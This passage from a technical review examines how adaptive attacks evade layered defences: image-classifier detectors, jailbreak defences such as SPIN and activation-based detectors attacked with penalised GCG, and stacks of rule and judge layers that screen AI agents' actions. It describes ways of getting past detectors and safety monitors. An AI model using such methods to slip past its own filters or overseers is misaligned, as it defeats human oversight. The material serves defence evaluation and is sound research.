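The weight can easily fall outside such a narrow range when the gradients are unequal. If the attack gradient becomes ten times shorter during the search and nothing else changes, $r$ becomes ten times larger. A weight that was exactly right is then far too high, so the steps lower the detector's score but raise the attack loss.

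These measurements are limited in two ways. First, the opposed gradients come from ordinary PGD images, and a search that accounted for the detector from the start might have reached images where the gradients conflict less. A search can also succeed even if one of the two losses rises for a while. Second, the conflict depends on the detector. For Yun and colleagues' other score, which measures how unstable the output is when the image changes slightly, the median cosine was close to zero on both clean and attack images.

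### Selective gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two attacks that do without the weight. In selective gradient descent, each step works on only one condition:

$$\text{step against}\;\begin{cases}\nabla L & \text{if } f(x')\neq t,\\ \nabla g & \text{if } f(x')=t.\end{cases}$$

The attack optimises only against the classifier until the classifier outputs the target label, then works only on lowering the detector's score. If the classifier stops outputting the target label, the attack switches back. The search therefore tends to move back and forth along the edge of the region where the classifier outputs that label, and the attack loss is unlikely to fall far below what success requires.

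The attack never adds the two gradients together, so if one is much longer than the other, this affects only the size of the steps. By contrast, a joint loss with excess penalties still has to balance the gradients whenever both conditions are unmet.

The method's weakness is that alternate steps can undo each other. Suppose $\nabla L=(3,1)$ and $\nabla g=(-2,1)$. Their dot product is −5 and their cosine is about −0.71, close to what Yun and colleagues measured. A small step of size $\alpha$ against $\nabla L$ lowers the attack loss by $10\alpha$ but raises the detector's score by $5\alpha$. A step against $\nabla g$ then lowers the score by $5\alpha$ and raises the attack loss by $5\alpha$. After both steps, the detector's score is back where it started and half the progress on the attack loss is lost. If the gradients had equal length and pointed in exactly opposite directions, the two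 steps would cancel out.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

The other method chooses between the conditions in the same way but removes the part of each step that would disturb the condition it is not working on. For a step on the classifier, this means subtracting the component along the detector's gradient:

$$\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g .$$

With the same vectors, $\nabla L\cdot\nabla g=-5$ and $\|\nabla g\|^2=5$, so the result is $(3,1)+(-2,1)=(1,2)$. Because the dot product of $(1,2)$ and $(-2,1)$ is zero, a small step against $(1,2)$ lowers the attack loss by $5\alpha$ without changing the detector's score. The selective attack took two steps to make the same progress. For a step on the detector, the roles are reversed and the direction is $(-0.5,\,1.5)$, which lowers the score by $2.5\alpha$ without changing the attack loss.

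The paper's formula for the step on the classifier, $\nabla L-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla L}\nabla g$, evidently swaps the two vectors in the projection. The accompanying text describes the result as orthogonal to $\nabla g$, but by the usual convention the subscript is the vector onto which one projects, so the formula subtracts the component of $\nabla g$ along $\nabla L$. For the example, that gives $(4.5,\,1.5)$, which is $1.5\,\nabla L$. A step against it would raise the detector's score by $7.5\alpha$, more than the unmodified step would. Anyone who implements the formula as written gets selective gradient descent with a distorted step size. Computing the dot product with $\nabla g$, which should be zero, is enough to catch the mistake.

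Even the correct version protects the other condition only approximately, because gradients change as the image moves and the detector's score can still drift over a step of realistic size. Taking the sign of each entry, as the standard PGD step does, would also change the direction so that it is no longer perpendicular to the other condition's gradient. For example, $(1,2)$ is perpendicular to $(-2,1)$, but its signs are $(1,1)$, and the dot product of $(1,1)$ and $(-2,1)$ is −1. Bryniarski and colleagues write their update without the sign.

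Removing the component also slows the attack. The remaining gradient has length $\|\nabla L\|\sqrt{1-c^2}$, or about 65% of the original at a cosine of −0.762. As the cosine approaches −1, this length approaches zero, and an attack that rescales its steps to a fixed length may then follow little more than noise. The orthogonal method, which is meant for opposed gradients, therefore has no direction to follow when they are exactly opposed.

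For a stack, the natural extension is to remove the attack gradient's components along the gradients of all the other layers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a few detectors would leave plenty of directions for the attack unless some combination of their gradients nearly lines up with the attack gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues tested only one detector at a time.

### Four detectors in 2021

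The four detectors they attacked came from papers published between 2019 and 2021, and no one had broken them before.

- **Honeypot.** The defenders train the classifier with planted patterns that offer attacks an easy route to a wrong label. The detector flags images whose inner activations resemble those the patterns produce.
- **Dense Layer Analysis.** A second network reads the activations of the classifier's dense layers and decides whether the image is adversarial.
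- **Sensitivity Inconsistency.** The detector compares the classifier with a twin that processes a transformed version of the image, and flags images on which the two differ too much.
- **Steganalysis.** The detector borrows statistics on neighbouring pixels from methods for finding messages hidden in images.

Bryniarski and colleagues report the attack success rate at a 5% false positive rate (SR@5) and at a deliberately extreme 50% (SR@50), where the detector rejects half of all harmless images. The results below use a perturbation bound of 0.01, which is about two and a half brightness levels out of 255.

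| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Selective, SR@5 | Orthogonal, SR@5 | Selective, SR@50 | Orthogonal, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

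At a bound of 0.031, or about eight brightness levels, every attack they ran reached an SR@5 of at least 99.6%. The attacks on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on one graphics processor, and those on ImageNet, where they tested the steganalysis detector, took a few hours. The Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis teams received the adversarial images and confirmed the results.

Honeypot shows how misleading a static attack can be. A one-step attack on the classifier alone reduced its accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the attack images from harmless ones almost perfectly.

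Orthogonal descent did not always do better than selective descent. On Dense Layer Analysis, the orthogonal attack succeeded 37.4% of the time and the selective attack 83%. The gradients there may have been so strongly opposed that removing the shared component left too little gradient for the attack to follow, although nobody seems to have checked. An evaluator who had run only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that the detector stopped most attacks at that bound.

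The 98.8% steganalysis result is somewhat weaker than it looks because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector. They replaced its original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network trained on the simpler of the paper's two sets of pixel statistics. The result is therefore evidence against those statistics more than against the complete published defence. They left out the selective attack because the rebuilt detector processed only one image per second.

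It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from avoiding perturbation waste. The comparison is with the attacks the defenders originally used, and the results include no carefully tuned weighted sum against the same four detectors. An attacker who tried a good range of weights might have broken some of them too. The results establish that the original evaluations were far too optimistic, but less clearly that the weighted sum was to blame. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage using their attacks blindly. They say that there are other ways to eliminate waste, and that attacking a future defence may require one of them.

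### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Yun and colleagues tested their own detector both ways. They report robust accuracy, the share of initially correct images for which the attack fails either to fool the classifier or to evade the detector. Subtracting this from 100% gives the attack success rate. At a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | Success at a bound of 0.01 | Success at a bound of 8/255 |
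|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 24.6% | 66.3% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=0.25$ | not reported | 76.6% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=0.5$ | not reported | 77.4% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=1$ | not reported | 79.3% |

Here the plain weighted sum beat orthogonal descent, the method designed to replace it, by 10 to 13 percentage points. The attacks may have differed in more than how they combined the two goals, because Yun and colleagues describe the weighted attack as fully end-to-end, with BPDA for the parts of the detector that block gradients. Even so, the result suggests that orthogonal descent is not always the stronger attack.

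The three weights probably don't include the best one, because the highest gave the strongest attack at every false positive rate tested. At a 5% false positive rate, the differences are within the variation between runs, but at 25% the attack's success rate rose from 45.7% with a weight of 0.25 to 55.5% with a weight of 1. The obvious next step is to test weights above 1.

This matters most for their best result, in which they combined the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, one trained on attack images so that it resists them. The same weighted attack succeeded only 6% to 7% of the time against this combination, at a 5% false positive rate. The low rate may well reflect a much stronger system, since adversarial training is among the better defences available. It could also reflect unsuitable weights, because the new classifier has different gradients and the weights that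 suited the undefended one may not suit it. The strongest attack again used the highest weight tried.

The orthogonal results at the smaller bound need similar care. Yun and colleagues list Dense Layer Analysis with a robust accuracy of 62.6%, not far below the 75.4% for their own detector. That 62.6% is exactly the result of the 2021 orthogonal attack, but the 2021 selective attack reduces Dense Layer Analysis to 17%. Because the two attacks gave such different results on the older detector, it is hard to know how the new one would perform against a selective attack.

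Other recent evaluations rely on joint objectives. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that tests whether the statistics of a batch of images differ from those of a harmless reference set. Their adaptive attack used PGD to raise the classifier's loss and lower the test statistic at the same time. With batches of ten images and a 5% false alarm rate, the detection rate fell from 100% under ordinary PGD to 81.8% under the adaptive attack. With batches of twenty, it stayed at 99.8%. When only one of the test's two statistics was used, the detection rate fell from 100% to 18.6% with ten images. Larger batches help the defender, but an attacker who needs only one or two successes can hide malicious queries among harmless ones. When 80% of a batch of fifty was harmless, the full test detected only 35% of the batches, even under ordinary PGD.

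*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second copy of the classifier as a verifier, using attacks aimed at both copies. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of about 5%, joint PGD got 57% of its successful targeted images past the verifier. The same kind of attack, aimed directly at four older detector scores, got 98% to 100% past them. Training against adaptive attacks accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In a test without it, the share that got past rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

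They repeated the test with two other attacks under the same perturbation bound and obtained 57.5% and 57.1%. The three results agree closely, but all three attacks optimised against the classifier and the detector jointly, so a weakness in that approach could affect all three. An attack that limited the total distortion instead of the change to each pixel got 95.6% past the verifier. Its budget was larger in one respect, because it allowed a total distortion of 3.0, whereas changing every pixel by the full 8/255 amounts to only 1.74.

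*GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, likewise uses four attacks that all try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. One takes a single step from the clean image, so it never uses the gradients that matter later in a search. Two others take 20 and 40 steps, far fewer than the 100 to 1,000 such attacks generally need to converge.

Perturbation waste seems most worth checking for in the verifier's results. Across the tests, the attacks reached their target label between 96.4% and nearly 100% of the time, yet the verifier still rejected about 43% of the successful images on CIFAR-10. If the target label led by a wide margin in those rejected images, the attack could have used some of its perturbation budget against the verifier instead. If the lead was narrow, the verifier is probably a real obstacle. A selective attack would help distinguish the two cases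 because it starts targeting the verifier as soon as the classifier outputs the target label.

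## When evading one layer makes another harder to evade

A better search helps only if a successful attack exists. That depends on how much of the perturbation budget is used up in evading each layer, and on whether the changes that evade one layer make the others easier or harder to evade.

### What another layer costs

The two-condition toy problem required $u\ge0.6$ to reach the goal and $v\ge0.7$ to evade the detector, with a change of length at most 1. The shortest change that does both is $(0.6,\,0.7)$, whose length is $\sqrt{0.36+0.49}$, or about 0.92, slightly under the limit.

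Now the defender adds a second detector, which accepts the change only if a third component $w$ is at least 0.5. The shortest change that would pass both detectors is $(0.6,\,0.7,\,0.5)$, whose length is $\sqrt{1.10}$, or about 1.05. This exceeds the budget, so no attack exists. An attack would still exist if the threshold on $w$ were at most about 0.39.

The result is different if the new detector also depends on $v$. Requiring $v\ge0.5$ makes evasion no harder, since every change that passes the first detector already meets this requirement. If the new detector instead requires $v\le0.5$, no budget is large enough to pass both, because the first requires $v\ge0.7$.

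| New detector accepts | Relation to the existing conditions | Shortest successful change |
|---|---|---|
| $w\ge0.5$ | Independent | 1.05 |
| $v\ge0.5$ | Overlapping | 0.92 |
| $v\le0.5$ | Contradictory | None |

Independent requirements of sizes $a_1,\dots,a_k$ combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the shortest change that meets them all has length $\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_k^2}$. Each added requirement lengthens this change by less than its own size. Eleven requirements of 0.3 need a change of length 0.995, which fits within the attacker's budget, while twelve need 1.04, which does not. A defender who adds weak independent layers therefore gains little from each one until the total exceeds that budget.

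Most pairs of conditions fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose that reaching the goal means moving a distance $a$ in one direction, that evading the detector means moving the same distance in another direction, and that $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The shortest change that does both has length

$$a\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}.$$

| Cosine $c$ | Shortest successful change |
|---|---|
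| 1 | $1.00a$ |
| 0.5 | $1.15a$ |
| 0 | $1.41a$ |
| −0.5 | $2.00a$ |
| −0.9 | $4.47a$ |
| −1 | None |

Opposed directions make the attack more expensive, steeply so towards the end, but only exact opposition rules it out.

Outright contradictions between layers should be rare in practice because harmless inputs have to pass every layer too. Two detectors that never accepted the same input would reject all traffic, so any contradiction has to be confined to inputs that reach the attacker's goal. For an image classifier, even that is possible only when the attacker has a limited budget for changing the image. An ordinary photograph of a dog gets the label "dog" and normally passes the detectors, so an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace a cat picture with that photograph. A filter that caught every harmful answer from a language model would create a true contradiction, since reaching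 the goal would mean getting caught, but real filters miss some harmful answers.

A trade-off is easy to mistake for a contradiction. In the original toy problem, only a narrow range of weights succeeds. Adding the condition on $w$ makes every choice of weights fail at least one condition. An evaluator who tried only a few weights would see the same pattern in both problems, with progress against one layer making another harder to evade. That pattern tends to appear whenever a search uses its whole budget, whether or not a successful attack exists.

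### The measured cost of combined defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combined defences on samples of up to 100 images to measure how hard they were to evade. They looked for the smallest distortion that worked, which corresponds to the shortest change in the toy problem.

One system combined three detectors from separate papers: a detection network that runs on the image, another that runs on the classifier's inner layers, and the kernel density detector. It flagged an image if any of them did. The attack used the extra "detected" class described earlier, with the highest of the three detector scores as its input, so it needed no weights to balance the detectors. On CIFAR-10, the distortion rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, and the changes remained invisible.

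He and colleagues also built attacks against each detector alone and tried them on the other two.

| Attack built against | Also fools the image network | Also fools the inner-layer network | Also fools kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | – |

The kernel density detector overlaps almost completely with the two networks, because almost any image that fooled either network also fooled it. He and colleagues suggest that such transfer explains why combining the detectors helped so little. It can only partly explain the result for the two networks, because about half the attacks on either one failed against the other, yet an attack designed for all three detectors still needed little extra distortion. Small changes to an image with thousands of pixel values can probably satisfy several distinct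 conditions at once.

Another defence used 21 classifiers on MNIST, with one generalist that covered all ten digits and 20 specialists that each covered only some. Exactly ten specialists covered each digit. To look fully convincing, an attack had to get the target label from the generalist and all ten specialists that covered that label. If these eleven requirements were independent and of equal size, they would multiply the distortion by $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3. The attack succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 2.50, which He and colleagues put at 81% more than for a single classifier.

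Even the 81% may be too high, because the single-classifier figure of 1.38 appears to come from untargeted attacks, while the attacks on the ensemble were targeted and therefore harder. Carlini and Wagner needed 2.05 for targeted attacks on a different undefended MNIST classifier.

The remaining defence, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, then flags the image if the outputs differ too much. He et al. attacked colour reduction and smoothing separately, then the full detector.

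| Defence | Average distortion, MNIST | Average distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, evading the full detector took 23% more distortion than evading colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took less, which is odd, because adding a condition can never make the smallest successful change smaller. Perhaps evading the full detector did not always require evading colour reduction. The full detector tolerates some disagreement, so it might accept an image whose reduced-colour copy still gets the correct label.

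The search against colour reduction may also have been poor. Rounding colours removes the gradient, so the attack optimised against the ordinary classifier and kept any image that stayed mislabelled after rounding. He et al. say this is not guaranteed to work. They also tried a method that searches over the rounded images. In the strictest MNIST setting, which allows only black and white pixels, both methods succeeded on every image, but the second had an average distortion of 7.49, compared with 3.86 for the first.

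Because all these distortions are upper limits on what an attacker needs, they can show that the combinations were weak, but the differences between rows don't reliably measure how the layers interact.

### Two checks designed to conflict

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to build checks that an attacker would struggle to pass at the same time. This is the defence whose code omitted the sign of the gradient. It relies on two properties of natural images that seem hard to reconcile. Random noise rarely changes an image's label, but a gradient search can find a small change that does.

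The noise check adds random noise to the image and flags it if the classifier's output shifts too much. The distance check runs a gradient attack on the submitted image and counts the steps until the label changes. It flags the image if the attack takes too many steps, because the image is then too far from the boundary between labels to look natural.

An ordinary attack moves an image just past the boundary, where noise can easily push it back, so the image fails the noise check. To resist noise, the attacker has to push the image deeper into the wrong class, and the distance check then needs more steps to move it out.

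Yu and colleagues showed this on 1,000 ImageNet images with an attack that tried both to change the label and to make the image stable under noise. After about 100 attack steps, the attack images were becoming as stable under noise as natural ones. At almost exactly that point, the number of steps needed to move them out of the wrong class began to distinguish them from natural images. By attack step 400, the 30th-to-70th percentile ranges of that number hardly overlapped between the two groups.

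This is good evidence that evading the noise check makes the distance check harder to evade. But the attack had no term for the distance check, so it was static with respect to that layer. The result shows only what happens when an attacker ignores the distance check.

Yu and colleagues then attacked both checks with their four-term loss. At a 20% false positive rate on ImageNet, the detector still caught 49% of attacks in the worst case, compared with the 0% they reported for earlier detectors. They concluded that attackers face a "fundamental trade-off" between the two checks.

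Both checks measure roughly the same quantity, the image's depth past the boundary. The noise check sets a minimum depth and the distance check sets a maximum. If the minimum is 0.7 and the maximum is 0.5, no attack can pass both, but if those values are swapped, any depth between them will pass. In either case, more depth makes the noise check easier to pass and the distance check harder, so this trade-off alone does not show which case applies. Natural images pass both checks, which is a reason to suspect that some range of depths satisfies both.

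Tramèr and colleagues looked for that window. They ran 100 steps of PGD to produce an image deep inside a wrong class, then searched along the line between it and the original. They first tested 1,000 evenly spaced points, which took several minutes per image because the defence runs its own gradient attack on every point. This search also sometimes missed a window that a finer one would have found.

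A binary search worked better. If a point resisted noise but was too deep, the search moved back towards the original image. If it was close enough to the boundary but unstable under noise, the search moved deeper. If it failed both checks, the attack started again from a new adversarial image. (The paper's written rule for updating the two ends of the search appears to swap them, but its description of which way to move is correct.)

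This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet while keeping to the original limit on changes to the image, and the defence detected none of the attacks. The checks did conflict, but some adversarial images could still pass them. The four-term loss had missed attacks that a search along a single line could find.

The defence's distance check had the same missing sign as the attack, so its step counts were a poor measure of distance from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have been more effective, but they leave open whether it would be more robust. A more accurate check could narrow the window, although it would still have to accept natural images.

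### What attackers give up to avoid detection

An attack that also targets a detector will usually fool the classifier somewhat less often. *Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) lets us estimate how much less. The defence combines an adversarially trained classifier with a detector that uses the classifier's early layers to find the training images most similar to the input. The system flags the input if most of these images have a different label from the one the classifier gave it.

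Zizzo and colleagues' adaptive attack starts with images that already fool the classifier, then pulls each one towards the centre of the wrong class in the detector's representation while trying to keep the wrong label. They tried a range of weights for this pull and found 15 most effective. They describe an inherent trade-off between evading detection and fooling the classifier.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a 10% false positive rate, their figures imply the following.

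| Outcome | PGD ignoring the detector | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the classifier | 77.4% | 71.1% |
| Fools the classifier and evades the detector | 20.3% | 48.7% |

The attack's success rate against the classifier fell by about six percentage points, but its overall success rate more than doubled. On MNIST, where adversarial training provided most of the defence, overall success rose from 2.4% to 4.4%. These results probably understate what an attacker could achieve, because the pull towards the centre of the class only approximates the detector's lookup. The pull also continues after the detector would accept the image, which may waste some of the perturbation.

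Yun and colleagues call their detector's two scores, for recovery and output instability, complementary, and each does detect some static attacks better than the other. On CIFAR-10, the recovery score ranked a random attack image above a random harmless one 85% of the time for Square Attack, which uses no gradients, while the instability score did so 97% of the time. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the recovery score did better, at nearly 100% compared with 97%.

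Scores that are complementary in this sense are not necessarily hard to evade together. Yun and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two scores on successful PGD images. The median cosine was −0.053, and both positive and negative values were common, so the scores were close to independent. In the toy formula, that median gives a shortest change of $1.45a$, only slightly more than the $1.41a$ for fully independent conditions.

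Their way of combining the scores does add some conflict. They convert each score to a scale on which harmless images follow a standard normal distribution, then flag an image if the sum of the squared scores exceeds a threshold. If the two scores were independent on harmless images, a 5% false positive rate would put that threshold close to 6. An image could then score 2.4 on one scale and 0 on the other, or 1.7 on both, but not 2.4 on both. An image that is borderline on one score must therefore stay close to 0 on the other, which is not required when each score has its own threshold. Squaring also makes unusually low scores count as suspicious, so an attacker cannot simply push both scores as low as possible.

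Most of the weighted-sum attacks still succeeded. The median cosine between the directions that fool the classifier and lower the recovery score was −0.762. With that value, the toy formula would give a shortest change of $2.9a$, about twice what independent conditions require. But Yun and colleagues measured the cosine on images from a static attack, so this result may greatly overstate the change needed for evasion.

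### SPIN, a layered defence for language models

The argument that layers force attackers into a losing trade-off also appears in work on chatbots. *SPIN* (Zhou, Yang and Mao, 2024) proposes a defence against jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to break its safety rules. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak also damages the model's ability to do simple tasks. Two layers use such tasks to detect attacks, and a third tries to undo attacks that get through.

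The repeat check has the model copy out the user's input, counts the single-character edits needed to turn the copy into the original, and divides by the average length of the two texts. On Llama-2, the system flags the input if the result is above 0.89, which is a loose threshold. If the model copied only the first 100 characters of a 200-character input, the score would be $100/150$, or 0.67, and the input would pass. The check probably catches refusals and unrelated replies more than omissions, and Zhou and colleagues report that models often refuse to repeat harmful requests.

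The interjection check adds an easy factual question to the end of the input and flags the input if the model fails to give the correct answer. In tests on harmless inputs, the model answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

The reversal step handles inputs that pass both checks. It adds five tokens (words or word fragments) before the input and changes them over 25 rounds to lower the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it. Every five rounds, the system checks whether the model now refuses. Reversal alone cut attack success by nearly half on both models tested, but it is slow. The full defence took an average of 16.3 seconds per request, compared with 2.8 seconds for the model alone.

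The main test used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request. SPIN cut static GCG's success rate on the chatbot Vicuna from 100% to 12.1%, and the attack never succeeded on Llama-2 with SPIN. SPIN also stopped all the handwritten and role-play jailbreaks.

For the adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues gave GCG the usual joint loss, with weighted penalties for the repeat check, the interjection check and the perplexity of the input. The perplexity penalty stands in for the reversal step, because running reversal at every attack step would take too much computation. They then varied the penalty weights on Vicuna and Llama-2 and recorded how often the attacks succeeded.

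They report that when the attacker put more weight on evading one layer, that layer became less effective, but the other layers usually caught the attack more easily. Overall, SPIN still reduced attack success by up to 76%. They call the attacker's position "lose-lose" because an attack that ignores the checks gets caught, while one that satisfies them has less optimisation left for its original goal.

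The "up to" weakens this result considerably, because 76% is the largest reduction in the sweep. An attacker can choose the weights, so the smallest reduction is the relevant one. The sweep also seems to have emphasised one layer at a time. If so, it repeats the problem with the 1,000 ImageNet images, where an attack aimed at one check did badly on another it had not been designed to pass. It would then provide little evidence about an attack that balances all the penalties.

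The interjection penalty also appears to contain an error. The printed formula is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, but the detector cannot be using it, since its threshold is 6.55 and a probability cannot exceed 1. The detector evidently uses the negative logarithm, in which case the threshold corresponds to a probability of about 0.14%. If the attack used the negative logarithm too, the results stand. If it minimised the printed formula instead, this part of the attack would have made the model worse at the question and therefore easier to catch.

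Even with the correct sign, the test covered only one family of attacks with a limited search. Zhou and colleagues describe GCG runs of up to 500 iterations per request, and GCG's strings stand out because they raise perplexity sharply. The lose-lose argument holds best for attacks like this, since making the text more coherent may well make the attack less effective.

The trade-off is much weaker for attacks that are coherent from the start. Zhou and colleagues say that handwritten jailbreaks have the same perplexity as harmless inputs, so the perplexity penalty does not restrict them, just as requiring $v\ge0.5$ does not restrict the attacker in the toy problem. They also found reversal less effective against such attacks. The repeat check stopped these attacks for a different reason. They usually told the model to ignore its other instructions, so it did not copy the text. But these were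 static tests of existing prompts. Zhou and colleagues report no adaptive version of a coherent attack, the case where their trade-off is most doubtful.

The false positive rate also needs more testing, because the harmless inputs were trivia questions, which are short and easy to copy. Long documents, computer code or unusual formatting could cause more false positives in the repeat check.

### Jailbreak detectors against evasion penalties

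A more recent study shows how little a single penalty can hinder an attacker. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four published detectors that read a language model's internal signals, along with their own detector, MTK. They set each threshold for about 5% false positives and attacked each detector separately, using GCG with a penalty designed for that detector. The models were again Llama-2 and Vicuna.

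| Detector | Llama-2: attacks detected | Llama-2: successful and undetected | Vicuna: attacks detected | Vicuna: successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

Against the four published detectors, attacks succeeded undetected an average of 60% of the time on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna. SaP accepts an input only if the model's internal state satisfies every inequality in a set, yet it detected none of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the internal state has so many dimensions that an attacker still has plenty of freedom after satisfying every inequality. The number of conditions evidently matters less than whether they conflict with the attacker's goal.

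MTK held up much better. At every layer of the language model, it checks how close the input is to known harmless prompts compared with known harmful ones, and it flags unusual patterns across the layers. An attacker's input therefore has to resemble harmless prompts throughout the model. Having to meet many related conditions may make evasion harder in this case.

The exact figures are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues calculate undetected success by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks that escape detection. This is correct only if successful attacks are as likely to escape as unsuccessful ones. For MTK, 72% of attacks on Llama-2 succeeded and 24% escaped detection, so the share that did both could be from 0% to 24%. On Vicuna it could be from 3% to 15%. MTK still performs much better than the other detectors, since the lowest possible figure for any of them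 is 39%.

The choice of penalty weights raises a stronger objection. For each detector, the study selected the weight that gave the most successful jailbreaks, whether or not the detector caught them. A higher weight might produce fewer jailbreaks but more undetected ones. MTK also has no usable gradient, so the attack had to rely on an approximation, and MTK's advantage could partly reflect a weaker attack. The study never combined the detectors, so it doesn't show how hard they would be to evade together.

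### Three explanations for a failed attack

A joint attack can fail because no solution exists within the budget, because the weights are poorly chosen, or because the optimiser is too weak. These causes can overlap, and a low attack success rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

In the toy problem, the shortest successful change has length 1.05, which proves that no attack fits within a budget of 1. For a neural network, an evaluator usually has only a list of failed searches, which can't prove this. Searching again with a slightly larger budget may help show why they failed. If attacks suddenly start to succeed, the original budget may well have been too small, although a larger budget also gives a poor search more attacks to find.

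One way to choose poor weights is to penalise an attack for failing conditions it does not need to meet. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with one detector for each label, where only the detector for the label the classifier assigns can reject the image. The designers' own attack tried to fool the detectors for every incorrect label. When Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed at one target label and its detector, the share of images on which the defence held fell from 30% to 11%, with the same perturbation budget and a 5% false positive rate. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered this share by only about one percentage point, which suggests that a weak optimiser accounted for little of the remaining 11%.

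The two attacks on colour reduction show how much the optimiser can matter. Both succeeded on every MNIST image, but one needed an average distortion of 3.86 and the other 7.49. With a distortion cap of 5, the same defence could have looked broken under one attack and fairly secure under the other.

For SPIN, it isn't clear that "no solution within the budget" has a definite meaning. A prompt has no agreed equivalent of a limit of eight brightness levels. The budget Zhou and colleagues describe limits optimisation effort, so an attacker could get around it by searching for longer. The reported results could reflect poor weights or a weak optimiser just as easily as a real conflict between the layers.

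## Why separate tests of the layers do not predict the stack

Joint attacks take a lot of resources to run and are hard to interpret when they fail. A less demanding approach is to test each layer on its own and calculate what the whole stack should let through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation, in which an attack gets past every layer with probability $\prod_i m_i$ if layer $i$ misses it with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1%.

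The calculation depends entirely on the layers failing independently. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of inputs that breach each of two layers, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two outcomes, counting a breach as 1 and a block as 0. If both layers face the same inputs, the share that breaches both is exactly

$$p_{\text{both}}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

The square root is the product of the two outcomes' standard deviations, so the second term is the covariance of the outcomes. When both layers have a breach rate of 0.1, the formula reduces to $0.01+0.09\rho$.

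| Correlation $\rho$ | Share that breaches both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair lets through more than five times as many attacks as the product rule predicts. The second layer still nearly halves the breach rate.

If the two rates differ, the correlation cannot reach 1, because the pair can't fail together more often than the stronger layer fails alone. With $p_1\le p_2$, the highest possible value is

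$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}} .$$

If two layers miss attacks at rates of 0.03 and 0.72, the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.11. A low correlation between a strong layer and a weak one therefore does not show that they have different blind spots.

### Correlated misses without an attacker

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured these correlations for layers that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One layer consisted of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others were language models acting as judges. The test used 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

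| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Product rule predicts | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' misses. The misses of the rules and the judge are almost uncorrelated.

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers, $\ln p_{\text{both}}/\ln g$, where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two layers with equal miss rates that always failed together would count as 1. The two judges count as 1.32 layers, and the rules with one judge count as 2.06. Using judges from different companies helped little, since pairs that included a judge from a third company counted as between 1.26 and 1.43 layers.

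Layers can fail together without sharing any mechanism, because some inputs are harder for every layer. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard to spot, and each of two layers independently misses half of these and catches everything else. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, but both miss 5%, which is close to what Yang found for the two judges. Eckhardt and Lee made this point about independently written software in 1985. Yang tried to measure how much of the judges' shared failure came from difficulty, but the estimate ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how the study measured difficulty and counted misses.

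The result for the rules and the judge is encouraging, but Yang does not call them independent, because the data were too sparse to establish it. Every layer missed most of the risky shell commands collected by another team, and on these commands pairs of rules and judges fell about midway between full overlap and independence. A layer can also improve without improving the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the three-judge stacks already stopped every additional action those rules caught.

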